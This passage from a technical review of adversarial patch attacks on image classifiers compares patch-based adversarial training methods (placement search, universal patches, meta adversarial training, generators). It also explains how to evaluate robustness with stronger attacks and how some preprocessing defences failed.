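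On GTSRB, training with optimised patches fixed in one corner gave less protection than training with randomly coloured patches all over the border (6.1% against 20.1%). On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, with 14.9% for the optimised patches and 0.1% for the random colours. Rao and colleagues suggest that, on GTSRB, location may have more effect than content.

The comparison is less equal than it looks because the budget counts only forward passes and leaves out backward ones. Under the assumption in the table, random placement with 50 updates takes more than twice as much compute as full search with 10 updates. A fairer comparison for that full-search classifier is random placement with 25 updates, which takes compute equivalent to about 75 forward passes. Full search then does better on CIFAR-10 (43.5% against 36.7%) but still does worse on GTSRB (76.8% against 83.6%).

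Both main findings hold after the correction. On CIFAR-10, this measure of computation is 150 for the 64.3% classifier and 175 for the 54.9% one, so the more robust method also needed less computation. On GTSRB, random search needed less computation than random placement with 50 updates and was more robust. But Rao and colleagues trained only one model for each configuration, and a repeat could change some of the smaller gaps.

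They did not combine 50 updates with a location search, which might have beaten every result in either table. Until someone tries it, it makes sense for a developer with a fixed budget to start with random positions and many colour updates, then check on their own images whether a search helps. For road signs, random search is a sensible first choice.

### Why clean accuracy did not fall

Training against patches did not reduce clean accuracy in these experiments, although training against faint noise usually does. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, clean accuracy was 90.3% after normal training and 91.2% after training with full search. On GTSRB, it was 97.3% after both.

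Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images differ enough from clean ones in pixel values that learning to classify them does not interfere with classifying clean images. They add that the patches may act as a regulariser, keeping the network from relying too heavily on details of its training images.

The paper's own control fits the second idea. Training with randomly coloured patches also raised clean accuracy, to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on GTSRB, so the small gains probably come from covering parts of the image and have little to do with the attack. Keeping half of each batch clean and banning central patches may also have helped, since DOA did neither and lost clean accuracy on road signs. Nobody has separated these explanations. The published clean accuracies omit the 64.3% classifier, so it is unclear whether the most robust CIFAR-10 model kept its clean accuracy.

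### Later methods for choosing the position

Fixing the sticker's design gives a cleaner test of position. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) did this with cartoon stickers on faces, keeping them off the facial features. They noticed that the positions where a sticker causes an error form clusters, which are similar from one network to another. So for training, they used a second network that takes a face as input and outputs a probability distribution over positions and rotations, made of five bell-shaped clusters. The training procedure draws sticker placements from this distribution, and a term in the loss keeps the distribution from shrinking to a single point.

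They compared this with two other kinds of training, testing all three on 1,000 faces with four attack methods that search for a patch position. The table shows the share of attacks each classifier withstood from whichever of the four methods worked best against it.

| Training | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15.7% | 46.8% |
| Stickers at random positions | 40.6% | 87.2% |
| Patches from a generator network | 84.6% | 81.2% |
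| Stickers from learned clusters | 94.0% | 92.2% |

Random placement was a poor substitute for learned positions with FaceNet, but with ArcFace it came within 5 points of them and beat the generator. The value of a search therefore depends on the network as well as the images. Variety also seems to matter. Against one of the attacks, FaceNet withstood 87.1% of attempts after training with a single cluster and 95.5% with five. The two-pixel search may therefore be limited by following only one path from one starting place for each training patch. But the stickers had fixed designs, so these results don't show how a developer should divide effort between position and colours.

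Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for the position search by using gradients. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) use a network that produces the patch and its coordinates together. The method blends neighbouring pixels when it pastes in the patch, so the coordinates can be fractional and gradients can be used to adjust them. With patches covering 2% of the image, undefended face classifiers withstood 41.2% of attacks at random positions and 23.6% at learned ones. The gap was smaller for classifiers of US road signs, which withstood 40.6% and 35.9% respectively. Li and Ji also report higher accuracy than DOA after adversarial training, but they changed how the patch's colours are generated as well as how its position is chosen, so the result does not isolate the effect of position.

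*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) instead gives every possible position a score. The attack places patches at the highest-scoring positions, then uses one gradient computation to update both the colours and the scores. Small changes in the scores often leave the patches where they were, so for scattered single pixels the method draws new random scores if the attack is failing and the positions have not changed for three iterations. The method avoids the extra forward passes that made full search slow, and it can handle several patches at once. Zhong and Liu report that it works much better than earlier attacks when only a few iterations are available, as in adversarial training, and that classifiers trained with it are the most robust they tested against sparse attacks.

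*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) searches without gradients. It makes random changes to the patch's position and colours, and keeps a change only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. The changes start large and shrink over time, so early on the patch can jump across the image rather than move two pixels at a time. For attackers who see only the classifier's output scores, this worked better than versions of PGD that estimate the gradient. It is also a useful check on a classifier trained with the two-pixel search, because it can find patches that search misses.

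Simpler placement methods are still used. *InfraQR* (2026), an attack on models that interpret infrared images, tests positions along the edge with a grey patch before optimising the patch's content. Its stated reasons are that optimising position and content together would add complexity and make patch designs harder to compare.

Random placement is also still common in training. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, hardened a person detector by pasting patches at random positions on a quarter of the people in its training images. They warn that with too many patches, the detector may treat a patch as part of a person and report people who are not there. They then optimised new patches against the hardened detector, trained again and repeated the cycle up to five times. Because new patches still reduced detection, the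 researchers conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. They did not search for training positions, and they tested with the patch at the centre of each person, so their results do not show whether better placement would have helped.

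## Training with universal patches and patch generators

Rao and colleagues make a new patch for every training image. A developer can also train against universal patches, but making one takes far longer than making a patch for a single image.

### Why universal patches are expensive

With image-specific patches, the training objective averages the worst loss on each image. A universal attacker has to fix the patch's contents d before seeing the image, so the maximum moves outside the average:

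min over θ of max over d of E[ L(θ, (1 − m) · x + m · d, y) ]

Here E averages over images, labels and random positions of the mask m. Estimating this average takes gradients from many images at every step. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) test their classifiers with attacks of 2,500 steps on batches of 64 images, or 160,000 image gradients for one patch. Rao and colleagues use 25 for most of their training patches.

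The patch also goes out of date quickly, because every weight update changes which patch does the most damage. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, note that existing attacks took several minutes to make one patch. Metzen and colleagues train for 75 passes over 100,000 images in batches of 128, or about 58,600 weight updates. Even at one minute per patch, making a new universal patch for each update would take 41 days. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, calls making new patches at every training step infeasible. That is fair for universal patches, but DOA and the method of Rao and colleagues do make new image-specific patches at every step.

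Maximising the average loss can also favour a patch that fools fewer images, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose one patch raises the loss to 60 on one image in ten and leaves it at zero on the others. Its average loss is 6. A second patch that gives all ten images a loss of 5 has a lower average, although it fools ten times as many. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) therefore caps the loss on each image. With a cap of 9, the first patch's average falls to 0.9, while the second's stays at 5.

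### Training on a fixed stock

The simplest shortcut is to make a set of patches once and paste them into the training images. *IPG* tests this on YOLOv5, an object detector. Making one conventional universal patch took 49.4 hours on a single graphics card. A faster method optimises a patch on a random sample of about 550 images, saves a copy, and then continues optimising it on a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, or 4.5 hours each, and the patches were only slightly weaker than the conventional one.

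The researchers then trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and patched images, using 50 of these patches. The table shows the share of objects the detector found.

| Patches in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 47.5% | 82.2% |
| The 50 training patches | 37.9% | 83.8% |
| Patches made against the detector being tested | 37.9% | 41.2% |

Training added 46 points against the old patches but only 3 against new ones, so it would offer little protection against an attacker who can rerun the patch generator. *IPG* nevertheless presents the last row as a significant gain in the detector's inherent robustness.

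Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, found a similar problem with a different defence, a classifier that flags images containing a patch. When they trained it on one patch, the best version was about 99% accurate on that patch, but the best average on nine other patches was 77% to 80%, depending on the dataset. These ready-made patches had not been optimised to evade the classifier.

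### One patch trained alongside the classifier

Universal adversarial training, developed by Shafahi and colleagues, keeps a single perturbation and updates it throughout training. For each batch, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, then takes one signed gradient step on the perturbation to raise the loss. Each weight update changes the classifier only slightly, so the perturbation from the last batch is a good starting point for the next. There is no inner loop, and training takes about twice as much computation as normal.

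Shafahi and colleagues designed the method for faint noise over the whole image, not for patches. Under a universal attack of that kind, it raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, from 3.9% to 42.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. A more efficient version computes the gradients for the weights and the noise in the same backward pass. It needs almost no more computation than normal training, but accuracy under attack reached only 28.3%. This version later developed into a family of methods called free adversarial training. *PBCAT*, Li's training method for object detectors, uses one of them to keep its computation close to that of normal training.

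### Meta adversarial training

Metzen and colleagues argue that a classifier can easily overfit to a single patch, even one that keeps changing, and that one gradient step at a time may not produce a strong patch. They propose meta adversarial training, which keeps a pool of 1,000 patches. Each patch starts as a shrunken training image and has a fixed target class and a fixed step size between 0.0001 and 0.1. The assigned targets keep the patches from all exploiting the same weakness. They tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, so five patches target each class.

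Each training image goes through four steps:

1. Draw five patches from the pool, paste each into the image at a random position, and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
2. Copy that patch and take five signed gradient steps on the copy, towards its target class.
3. Update the classifier's weights using the patched image and its true label.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the copy.

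Suppose a pixel in the stored patch has the value 0.40, the step size is 0.03, and all five steps increase it. The pixel in the copy ends at 0.55, and the stored pixel becomes 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.4375.

The stored patch moves only part of the way because five steps on one image partly fit the patch to that image. Over many images, the changes that help everywhere add up and the others tend to cancel. This update rule comes from Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm for finding good starting points instead of finished solutions. Each stored patch is used about 100 times per pass through the data on average, so it benefits from about 500 gradient steps, although training computes only five per image. Universal adversarial training is the special case with one patch, one gradient step and a full move.

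Training took about two days on one graphics card, one hour longer than ordinary adversarial training with five steps per patch. Normal training took 11 hours.

### Overfitting to the training attack

The test patches measured 24×24 pixels, 14% of the image, and appeared at random positions. Metzen and colleagues ran each attack with many combinations of settings and kept the lowest accuracy. Some attacks started from random colours, some from a real image, and some from patches that had worked earlier in training. Others allowed only smooth patterns. The figures are averages over five training runs.

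| Training | Clean | Random start | Image start | Smooth patterns | Earlier patches | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Image-specific patches | 57% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 55% | 53% |

Universal adversarial training looks fairly robust when the attack patch starts from random colours, with 41% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 9% when the patch starts from an image. The single patch used in training had also started from random colours, so the classifier evidently became robust to the patches that such a search tends to find rather than to patches in general. Testing only with random starts would have overestimated its accuracy under attack more than fourfold.

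Metzen and colleagues tested this explanation by starting all the patches in their pool from random colours. Accuracy stayed at 56% against attacks that started from random colours, but fell to 32% against attacks that started from images and to 23% in the worst case. So a pool of 1,000 patches does not prevent overfitting if they all start from the same kind of noise. The other parts of the method matter less. Worst-case accuracy was 45% with one gradient step instead of five, 48% without the choice among five patches, and 50% without target classes or with a full move in the last step.

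The full method could in turn have overfitted to patches that start from images. The results with smooth patterns count against this, as does a test with *Sparse-RS*, the gradient-free search by Croce and colleagues, which left accuracy at 57%. The *Sparse-RS* result is weaker evidence, because after training on image-specific patches, the search left accuracy at 23% while gradient attacks reduced it to 6%.

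That 6% is surprising, since robustness to image-specific patches should carry over to universal ones. The likely reason is that the training patches were weak. They started from random colours each time and were updated for only five steps, with step sizes drawn from the same range as in the pool. Half of those step sizes are below about 0.003, so in half of the training patches no pixel value moved by more than 0.016. Small steps do no harm in the pool, because they accumulate there. Training with the 25 or 50 updates that Rao and colleagues used would have been a fairer comparison, but nobody seems to have run it.

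The 53% applies to universal patches in random places. An attacker who picks the worst position, or tailors the patch to the image, might do considerably better. Within those limits the result is impressive, because clean accuracy rose by 4 points and the classifier under attack did almost as well as a normal one does on clean images.

The method also worked on a traffic light detector, with a pool of only ten patches. The patches covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a light. Metzen and colleagues scored the detector by average precision, which falls when it misses lights or reports ones that do not exist. Under attack, the score fell from 41% to 9% with normal training and to 26% with universal adversarial training. With meta adversarial training, it fell to 35% if the pool started from random colours and to 38% if it started from images. Most of the damage to the normally trained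 detector came from false lights, which it reported on or near the patch.

### Networks that generate patches

A developer can also train a second network, a generator, to produce the patches. Once trained, it makes a patch in a single forward pass. The developer alternates between training the generator and the classifier, so the patches change as the classifier does.

The generator in Vax-a-Net takes random numbers and a target class, and outputs a universal patch for that class. Gittings and colleagues first trained it for 500 epochs against a fixed ImageNet classifier, until about 80% of its attacks succeeded, and then alternated between training the generator and training the classifier. The classifier's loss has three parts, which penalise it for mislabelling patched images, mislabelling clean images, and failing to recognise genuine images of the target class. Without the last part,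 a classifier could defeat a toaster patch by never predicting "toaster". The whole process took two to three hours on one graphics card.

They tested the defence with the attack of Brown and colleagues, which they had not used in training. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-19, one of three networks they trained.

| Patch size | Undefended | Defended, old patches | Defended, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|
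| 10% of the image | 4.1% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| 25% of the image | 0.6% | 49.5% | 14.7% |

The old patches were optimised against the undefended network, and the new ones against the defended network. As with the fixed stock, the new patches worked better than the old, but here the network kept a large part of its gain in robustness, at least for the smaller patch size. The test used only patches aimed at the same ten classes as the generator, so the network might be less robust to patches aimed at ImageNet's other 990 classes.

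Gittings and colleagues also photographed a printed patch on or near everyday objects. Of the 126 photographs, the undefended network classified 9 correctly and the defended network classified 71 (56%) correctly. They used the same patch for both networks, so the test does not measure how well the defence would work against a printed patch made specifically for it.

*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, by Li and Ji, instead trains a generator to make a separate patch for each image. The generator took 2.8 seconds to attack 470 faces, compared with 129 seconds for DOA's attack with the gradient shortlist and 249 seconds with exhaustive search. Training is not necessarily faster, since Li and Ji trained for 1,000 epochs on faces and 5,000 on road signs, and they don't report total training times.

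### Occlusion training on ImageNet

Li and Ji also compared their method with DOA on ImageNet, using VGG-19 and patches of three sizes.

| Training | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 5% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.6% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Faint noise (PGD) | 62.4% | 45.4% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| DOA, gradient shortlist | 61.9% | 52.8% | 51.1% | 47.3% |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 62.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
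| Patch generator | 62.2% | 58.3% | 56.9% | 53.2% |

DOA therefore works on a task with 1,000 classes, not just on ten faces or a few kinds of road sign. The generator beat DOA with exhaustive search by about 3 to 4 points, but this modest gain might not hold up against a stronger attack, since the test attack, LaVAN, seems to have run for only 50 iterations. The column for 1% patches is also doubtful, because the undefended network's 41.4% accuracy is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, in which LaVAN succeeded on 89% of images at that patch size.

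The more striking result is that clean accuracy fell from about 77% to 62%. The paper's appendix gives the original network's accuracy as 72.4%, so the fall may have been about 10 points instead of 14. Adversarial patches are probably not the main cause, because all four robust networks ended within half a point of one another, including the one trained on faint noise. All four were trained on just 10,000 images, ten per class, from the 1.2 million available.

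Gittings and colleagues used the full training set, kept clean images in the loss, and found no drop in clean accuracy. Their Inception-ResNet-v2 improved slightly, from 78.8% to 80.3%. Fine-tuning VGG-19 on the same 10,000 images without patches would show how much of its drop in clean accuracy comes from the small training set, but Li and Ji report no such control.

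## Testing the trained classifier with stronger attacks

During training, the developer has to make new patches for many images, so each patch gets only a few gradient steps. The developer runs the final test only once, on perhaps a thousand images, so can use thousands of steps on each. The extra steps matter because a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works and a single successful attack disproves this. They advise anyone who has built a defence to try as hard as possible to break it.

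### A testing procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks early.

1. Attack the final model. Make new patches against the exact weights that will go into use, together with any preprocessing. This exposes a defence that works only on old patches.
2. Raise the number of iterations until accuracy stops falling. This exposes an attack that stopped too early.
3. Add random restarts, which expose images where one run got stuck on a minor peak of the loss.
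4. Search over locations, to find weak spots that a fixed or random placement misses.
5. Vary the starting patch, using random colours, real images and patches that worked before. This exposes overfitting to the training attack, as when universal adversarial training failed against patches that started from images.
6. Add an attack that does not use gradients, such as *Sparse-RS*. It can expose gradients that lead the other attacks the wrong way.
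7. Count an image as robust only if the classifier gets it right in every run of every attack.

The attacks should be of different kinds. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that close variants of PGD are unlikely to give very different results from PGD. The attacks should also stay within the stated threat model. Rao and colleagues ruled out patches over the middle of the image, so an attack that uses one does not break their defence. Carlini and colleagues still consider results from outside the threat model useful.

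### How accuracy falls with more computation

Rao and colleagues measured the effect of steps 2 and 3 on CIFAR-10. They placed 8×8 patches at random positions, without a location search, and varied the number of colour updates. The table gives robust accuracy with 3 restarts in every column except the last, which uses 30 restarts of 100 iterations.

| Training patches | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 100, 30 restarts |
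|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours, random position | 45.3% | 23.9% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Optimised colours, fixed corner | 68.8% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 36.2% | 26.1% | 28.8% |
| Optimised colours, random position | 83.6% | 83.3% | 83.2% | 81.9% | 62.1% | 42.8% | 67.0% |

The accuracy of the classifier in the bottom row falls to 42.8% when the attack runs for 1,000 iterations, but shorter attacks make it look very robust. Increasing the iterations from 10 to 100 lowers its accuracy by only 1.7 points. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations until the curve levels off, and doubling the iterations as a check. Doubling from 25 to 50 changes this classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 points, so a tester who stopped there would have reported an accuracy of 83%.

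The classifier probably learned to withstand only the patches that the training attack could find in 25 updates, so a longer search finds others that fool it. The top row fits this explanation, since that classifier never saw an optimised patch in training and its accuracy drops from the start. Tests of an adversarially trained classifier therefore need attacks that run far longer than the training attack. Here the large fall in accuracy appeared only between 4 and 20 times the training length.

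Three restarts of 1,000 iterations and thirty restarts of 100 both use 3,000 updates, but the long runs reduced the bottom classifier's accuracy to 42.8%, while the short runs reduced it only to 67.0%. Against the classifier trained on random colours, the short runs did slightly better. A tester cannot know in advance which will work better, and should try both.

The restart figures also show that some images are much easier to attack than others. The bottom classifier gets about 91% of clean images right and 81.9% after three restarts, so it keeps about nine in ten of its correct answers. If every image were equally vulnerable, each further set of three restarts would also lose a tenth of the remaining correct answers, and after thirty restarts the classifier would get only about 32% of images right. The measured figure is more than twice as high. Short runs evidently keep breaking the same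 weak images, while many of the others are misclassified only after a longer search.

When Rao and colleagues combined all 33 runs and scored each image by its worst result, accuracy fell to 39.1%. The short runs had therefore broken 37 images that the long ones missed. Reporting only the lowest accuracy from any single attack would have hidden this. For example, if one attack breaks images 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 5, each alone leaves an accuracy of 70%, but using both leaves 50%.

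A weak test can also hide differences between defences. Under the full test of 33 runs, the classifier trained with full search scored 54.9%, about 18 points ahead of those trained with random positions and random search. Under a weaker test, which used full location search with 3 restarts of 50 iterations, the random-position, random-search and full-search classifiers scored 74.3%, 74.0% and 75.6%, so searching for positions during training would have seemed a waste of computation.

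### Why a plateau is not a proof

If accuracy stops falling as the attack gets longer, more steps of the same kind from the same starting points are finding little more. This is evidence of robustness, because longer searches often uncover weaknesses. But the search covers only a tiny part of the possible patches, so a successful one may exist elsewhere. In the bottom row of the table, accuracy levels off between 10 and 50 iterations, then falls by 40 points.

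Adding restarts to an attack can lower a classifier's accuracy even when adding more steps no longer does. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a test with faint noise instead of patches. Raising the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside tester, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. Mosbach used a subset of 1,000 images, so chance could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

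A curve that is still falling is easier to interpret, because it means the attack was too weak. Rao and colleagues stopped at 1,000 iterations, although the last doubling, from 500, had lowered the bottom classifier's accuracy by 19 points. By the rule in step 2, their test was unfinished. That classifier's true robust accuracy may be well below the 36.7% they report with location search. They give no such curve for the classifier trained with full search, so its 54.9% may also be too high.

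### Searching positions

Testing a classifier only with patches in the location used for training can greatly overstate its robustness. On GTSRB, a classifier trained on patches in one corner kept 97.0% accuracy when Rao and colleagues attacked that corner. Its accuracy fell to 14.4% with patches at random positions and to 6.1% with full location search.

A location search lowers accuracy less when the attack already uses many restarts from random positions. Against the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on random positions, adding random location search to 3 restarts of 50 iterations lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 73.7% and required one extra forward pass per iteration. With all 33 runs, even full location search lowered it only from 39.1% to 36.7%, probably because the restarts had already covered much of the image.

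For small images, a tester could try every patch position instead of searching for a good one. In Rao and colleagues' setting, an 8×8 patch has 336 allowed positions, so one run of 100 iterations at each would take 33,600 updates per image, less than six times as many as they used.

### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can use gradients has more information than one who sees only the classifier's scores, and should do better. Croce and colleagues confirmed this on undefended ImageNet networks, using 20×20 patches. VGG withstood 1.7% of attacks with the gradient method of Rao and colleagues, compared with 12.2% with *Sparse-RS*, which uses only scores and was allowed up to 10,000 queries. ResNet withstood 17.8% and 20.5%, respectively. *Sparse-RS* is therefore a good check on a gradient patch attack, though not a replacement for one. If it succeeds on images where the gradient attack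 failed, the gradient attack needs to be improved.

A gradient attack overstated a classifier's robustness in a related setting, where the attacker changes 24 scattered pixels instead of a patch. The classifier, trained on faint noise, kept 31.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the gradient attack but only 14.3% under *Sparse-RS*. Croce and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of pixels, because each pixel is either selected or not and small continuous steps are poorly suited to making that choice. A patch's position is also a discrete choice, although there are far fewer positions to try than sets of 24 pixels.

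Gradients can also take too much computation to obtain. Two classifiers of handwritten digits ran 50 steps of gradient descent 1,000 times for every prediction, so their designers had tested them only with attacks that need no gradients. The designers' own attack left accuracies of 69% and 77%, which Croce and colleagues cut to 45% and 49% on 100 images using *Sparse-RS*.

### Gradients that mislead the attack

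A defence can defeat PGD by making the gradient useless, even if the classifier remains just as vulnerable as before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some included an operation with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some passed the image through so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

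They list five warning signs, which carry over to patches as follows:

- A single large gradient step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without gradients works better than a white-box attack.
- The classifier keeps some accuracy even when the patch may cover the whole image.
- Patches drawn at random succeed where the gradient attack fails.
- Larger patches do not work better than smaller ones.

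When Rao and colleagues tried different patch sizes on an undefended GTSRB classifier, 11×11 patches were slightly less effective than smaller ones. Under their placement rule, every allowed 8×8 patch fits inside an allowed 11×11 patch, and the attacker could leave the extra pixels unchanged, so the larger patch cannot really be weaker. The result probably reflects a poor attack rather than a strength of the classifier. Rao and colleagues suggest that the larger patch had too little room to move during the location search, which would make this a failure of the search.

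Even a defence that shows none of the five signs may still have misleading gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and argue that the five signs miss some cases. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

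Adversarial training did comparatively well in the study by Athalye and colleagues. The classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under faint noise, and Athalye and colleagues did not believe that it relied on misleading gradients. Their attacks succeeded on some images, as one would expect if the gradients were sound, and Mądry and colleagues had already checked for all five signs of misleading gradients. But this result is for faint noise, and a classifier trained on patches needs its own checks because a network can learn weights that send gradient attacks in the wrong direction.

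### How two preprocessing defences failed

Chiang and colleagues studied two defences that alter an image before it reaches an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and showed how leaving part of the defence out of the attack affects the test result.

Local gradient smoothing relies on the fact that colours usually change sharply from pixel to pixel inside an adversarial patch. The filter computes g, a normalised measure of that local change, and darkens each pixel accordingly:

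filtered pixel = x · (1 − λ · g)

For example, with λ set to 1, a pixel value of 0.80 drops to 0.08 in a busy area where g is 0.9 and stays at 0.80 in a smooth area where g is 0.

Digital watermarking instead uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to find regions where many pixels have an unusually strong influence on the loss, and masks those regions out. This lowers clean accuracy by 12 points.

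Chiang and colleagues first attacked the classifiers while ignoring the filters, and largely reproduced the published results. Then they included the filters in the attack. For smoothing, they computed gradients through the filter itself. Some of its steps have no usable gradient, but the rest gave the attack enough to work with. For watermarking, they used an approximation from Athalye and colleagues:

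1. Run the patched image through the filter and the classifier, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image.
3. Use that gradient to update the patch in the original image, as though the filter had changed nothing.

The approximation works when the filter's output is close to its input. Each step is slightly inaccurate, but the patch still improves over many steps.

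The table gives accuracy when the patch may go only in the corners.

| Patch | Smoothing, ignored by the attack | Smoothing, included | Watermarking, ignored | Watermarking, included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52×52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60×60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The paper that introduced local gradient smoothing had reported that the defence withstood this same approximation. Testing a defence with one adaptive attack is therefore not enough if that attack is poorly fitted to it.

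These defences failed for a different reason than the one behind the falling accuracies in the Rao table. The earlier tests of smoothing and watermarking had optimised patches against the classifier without the filter, and the filter then made those patches ineffective. Other patches could pass through the filter and still cause an error, but the attack did not search for them. More iterations would probably have helped little, because each one improved the patch against the classifier alone.

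An adversarially trained classifier has no separate filter that an attack could leave out, so ordinary PGD already attacks the whole system. The usual problem is that PGD stops too soon. Accuracy falls as the search gets longer, but so far some robustness has remained. Under the full test, the classifier trained on patches at random positions had 36.7% accuracy, compared with 0% for the undefended one.

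Filters remain popular for object detectors. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences on person detection in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Under standard attacks, local gradient smoothing raised average precision from 30.7% to 71.6%, averaged over 11 detectors. An attacker could again get around this filter fairly easily, this time by adding a loss term that favours smooth patches.

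Zheng and colleagues found that a defence called PAD held up much better against adaptive attacks. They attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes it hard to optimise a patch using gradients. They attribute the relative success of another defence, DIFFender, to the randomness of its image generator. Both explanations should worry testers, because Athalye and colleagues found ways to work around complexity and randomness in defences. A gradient-free attack, or one that averages gradients over many random draws, would test these two defences better.

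Their explanation for two other methods, Zmask and Jedi, is more reassuring. Zmask detects unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi detects areas of the image with unusually high information content. Patches seem to need these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them to avoid detection also weakens the patch.

### Old patches and re-optimised patches

Testing an adversarially trained model with patches made before the training is like leaving the defence out of the attack. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*. They adapted CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions, to infrared images and then attacked it. Their universal patch is a grid of curved lines, which a person can wear as cold packs under a jacket. They tested it digitally on 300 images of people that the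 model had recognised correctly.

The patch fooled the undefended model on 94.3% of the images. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on images carrying randomly bent, rotated and rescaled versions of the patch, which cut the patch's success rate to 15.3%. But when they optimised a new patch against the fine-tuned model, it succeeded on 78.0% of the images, so most of the apparent robustness applied only to the patch used in training.

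This is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it may seem. The fine-tuning used variations on an existing patch rather than new patches generated as the model changed, so it resembles training on a fixed set of patches. Hu and colleagues also updated only a small set of added weights and froze the rest of the model. However, their attack used the model's internal image features but not its gradients, and a white-box attack that used gradients might bring accuracy below 22.0%.

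The same study reports accuracies of 54.7% for digital watermarking and 75.3% for a version that is given the patch's location. Hu and colleagues did not report a re-optimised attack on either. Given what happened to watermarking on ImageNet, neither figure should count as evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the defence.

A developer might respond to a re-optimised patch by training on it too, and then repeating the cycle. Bayer and colleagues tried this for up to five rounds with the object detector YOLOv10. They added either one or three new patches per round, and trained either on the latest patches alone or on all the patches so far. They tested each detector with four separate patches optimised against it. As a control for the effect of covering part of a person, they also used plain grey patches, which lowered the original detector's average precision from about 0.59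 to 0.52.

When each training round used one new patch and kept none from earlier rounds, adversarial patches lowered average precision by a further 0.10 on average, and by up to 0.16. With three new patches per round, detectors resisted the patches from their own round better, but the next round's detector did worse against those patches. Keeping all the earlier patches in training prevented this. Later detectors tended to be more robust on average, but none of the four schemes fully restored performance under new patches to the level with grey patches.

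Five rounds are too few to tell whether the cycle would eventually settle. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise, which limited how far Bayer and colleagues could take the experiment. The patches were also larger in training, measuring 75% to 90% of the shorter side of the box around a person, compared with 50% in the main test. That mismatch and the small number of training patches may each explain some of the remaining weakness. The experiment is good evidence that a few rounds of retraining are not enough, but it does not show that adversarial training has to fail.

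### What an empirical result warrants

The result shows only that the classifier trained with full search has a true robust accuracy of at most about 55% on images like those in CIFAR-10, against one 8×8 patch kept off the central 10×10 pixels. Under a different threat model, with a universal patch aimed at one class, the same classifier scored 90.9%, almost as high as its clean accuracy. Neither figure applies directly to photographs of real objects.

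The bound also has a sampling error, because Rao and colleagues tested 1,000 images. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.549 and n = 1,000, this is 3.1 points, which gives an interval from 51.8% to 58.0%. The interval allows for the choice of test images, but not for patches that the attack missed. Its lower end is therefore not a lower bound on robustness, and the true figure could be 40% or less.

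Using all 10,000 test images would shrink the margin to about 1 point but take ten times the computation. For this classifier, moving from the weak test to the strong one lowered the measured accuracy by 20.7 points. A tester with spare computation should usually strengthen the attack before adding more images.

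## Certificates from interval bounds and from limiting a patch's reach

In 2020, researchers published two ways to certify a classifier's answer against every allowed patch. One is to compute interval bounds, which give the range that each number inside the network could take, whatever the patch contains. The other is to build the classifier from many predictions, each based on a small piece of the image, so that a patch can change only some of them.

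### From pixel ranges to score ranges

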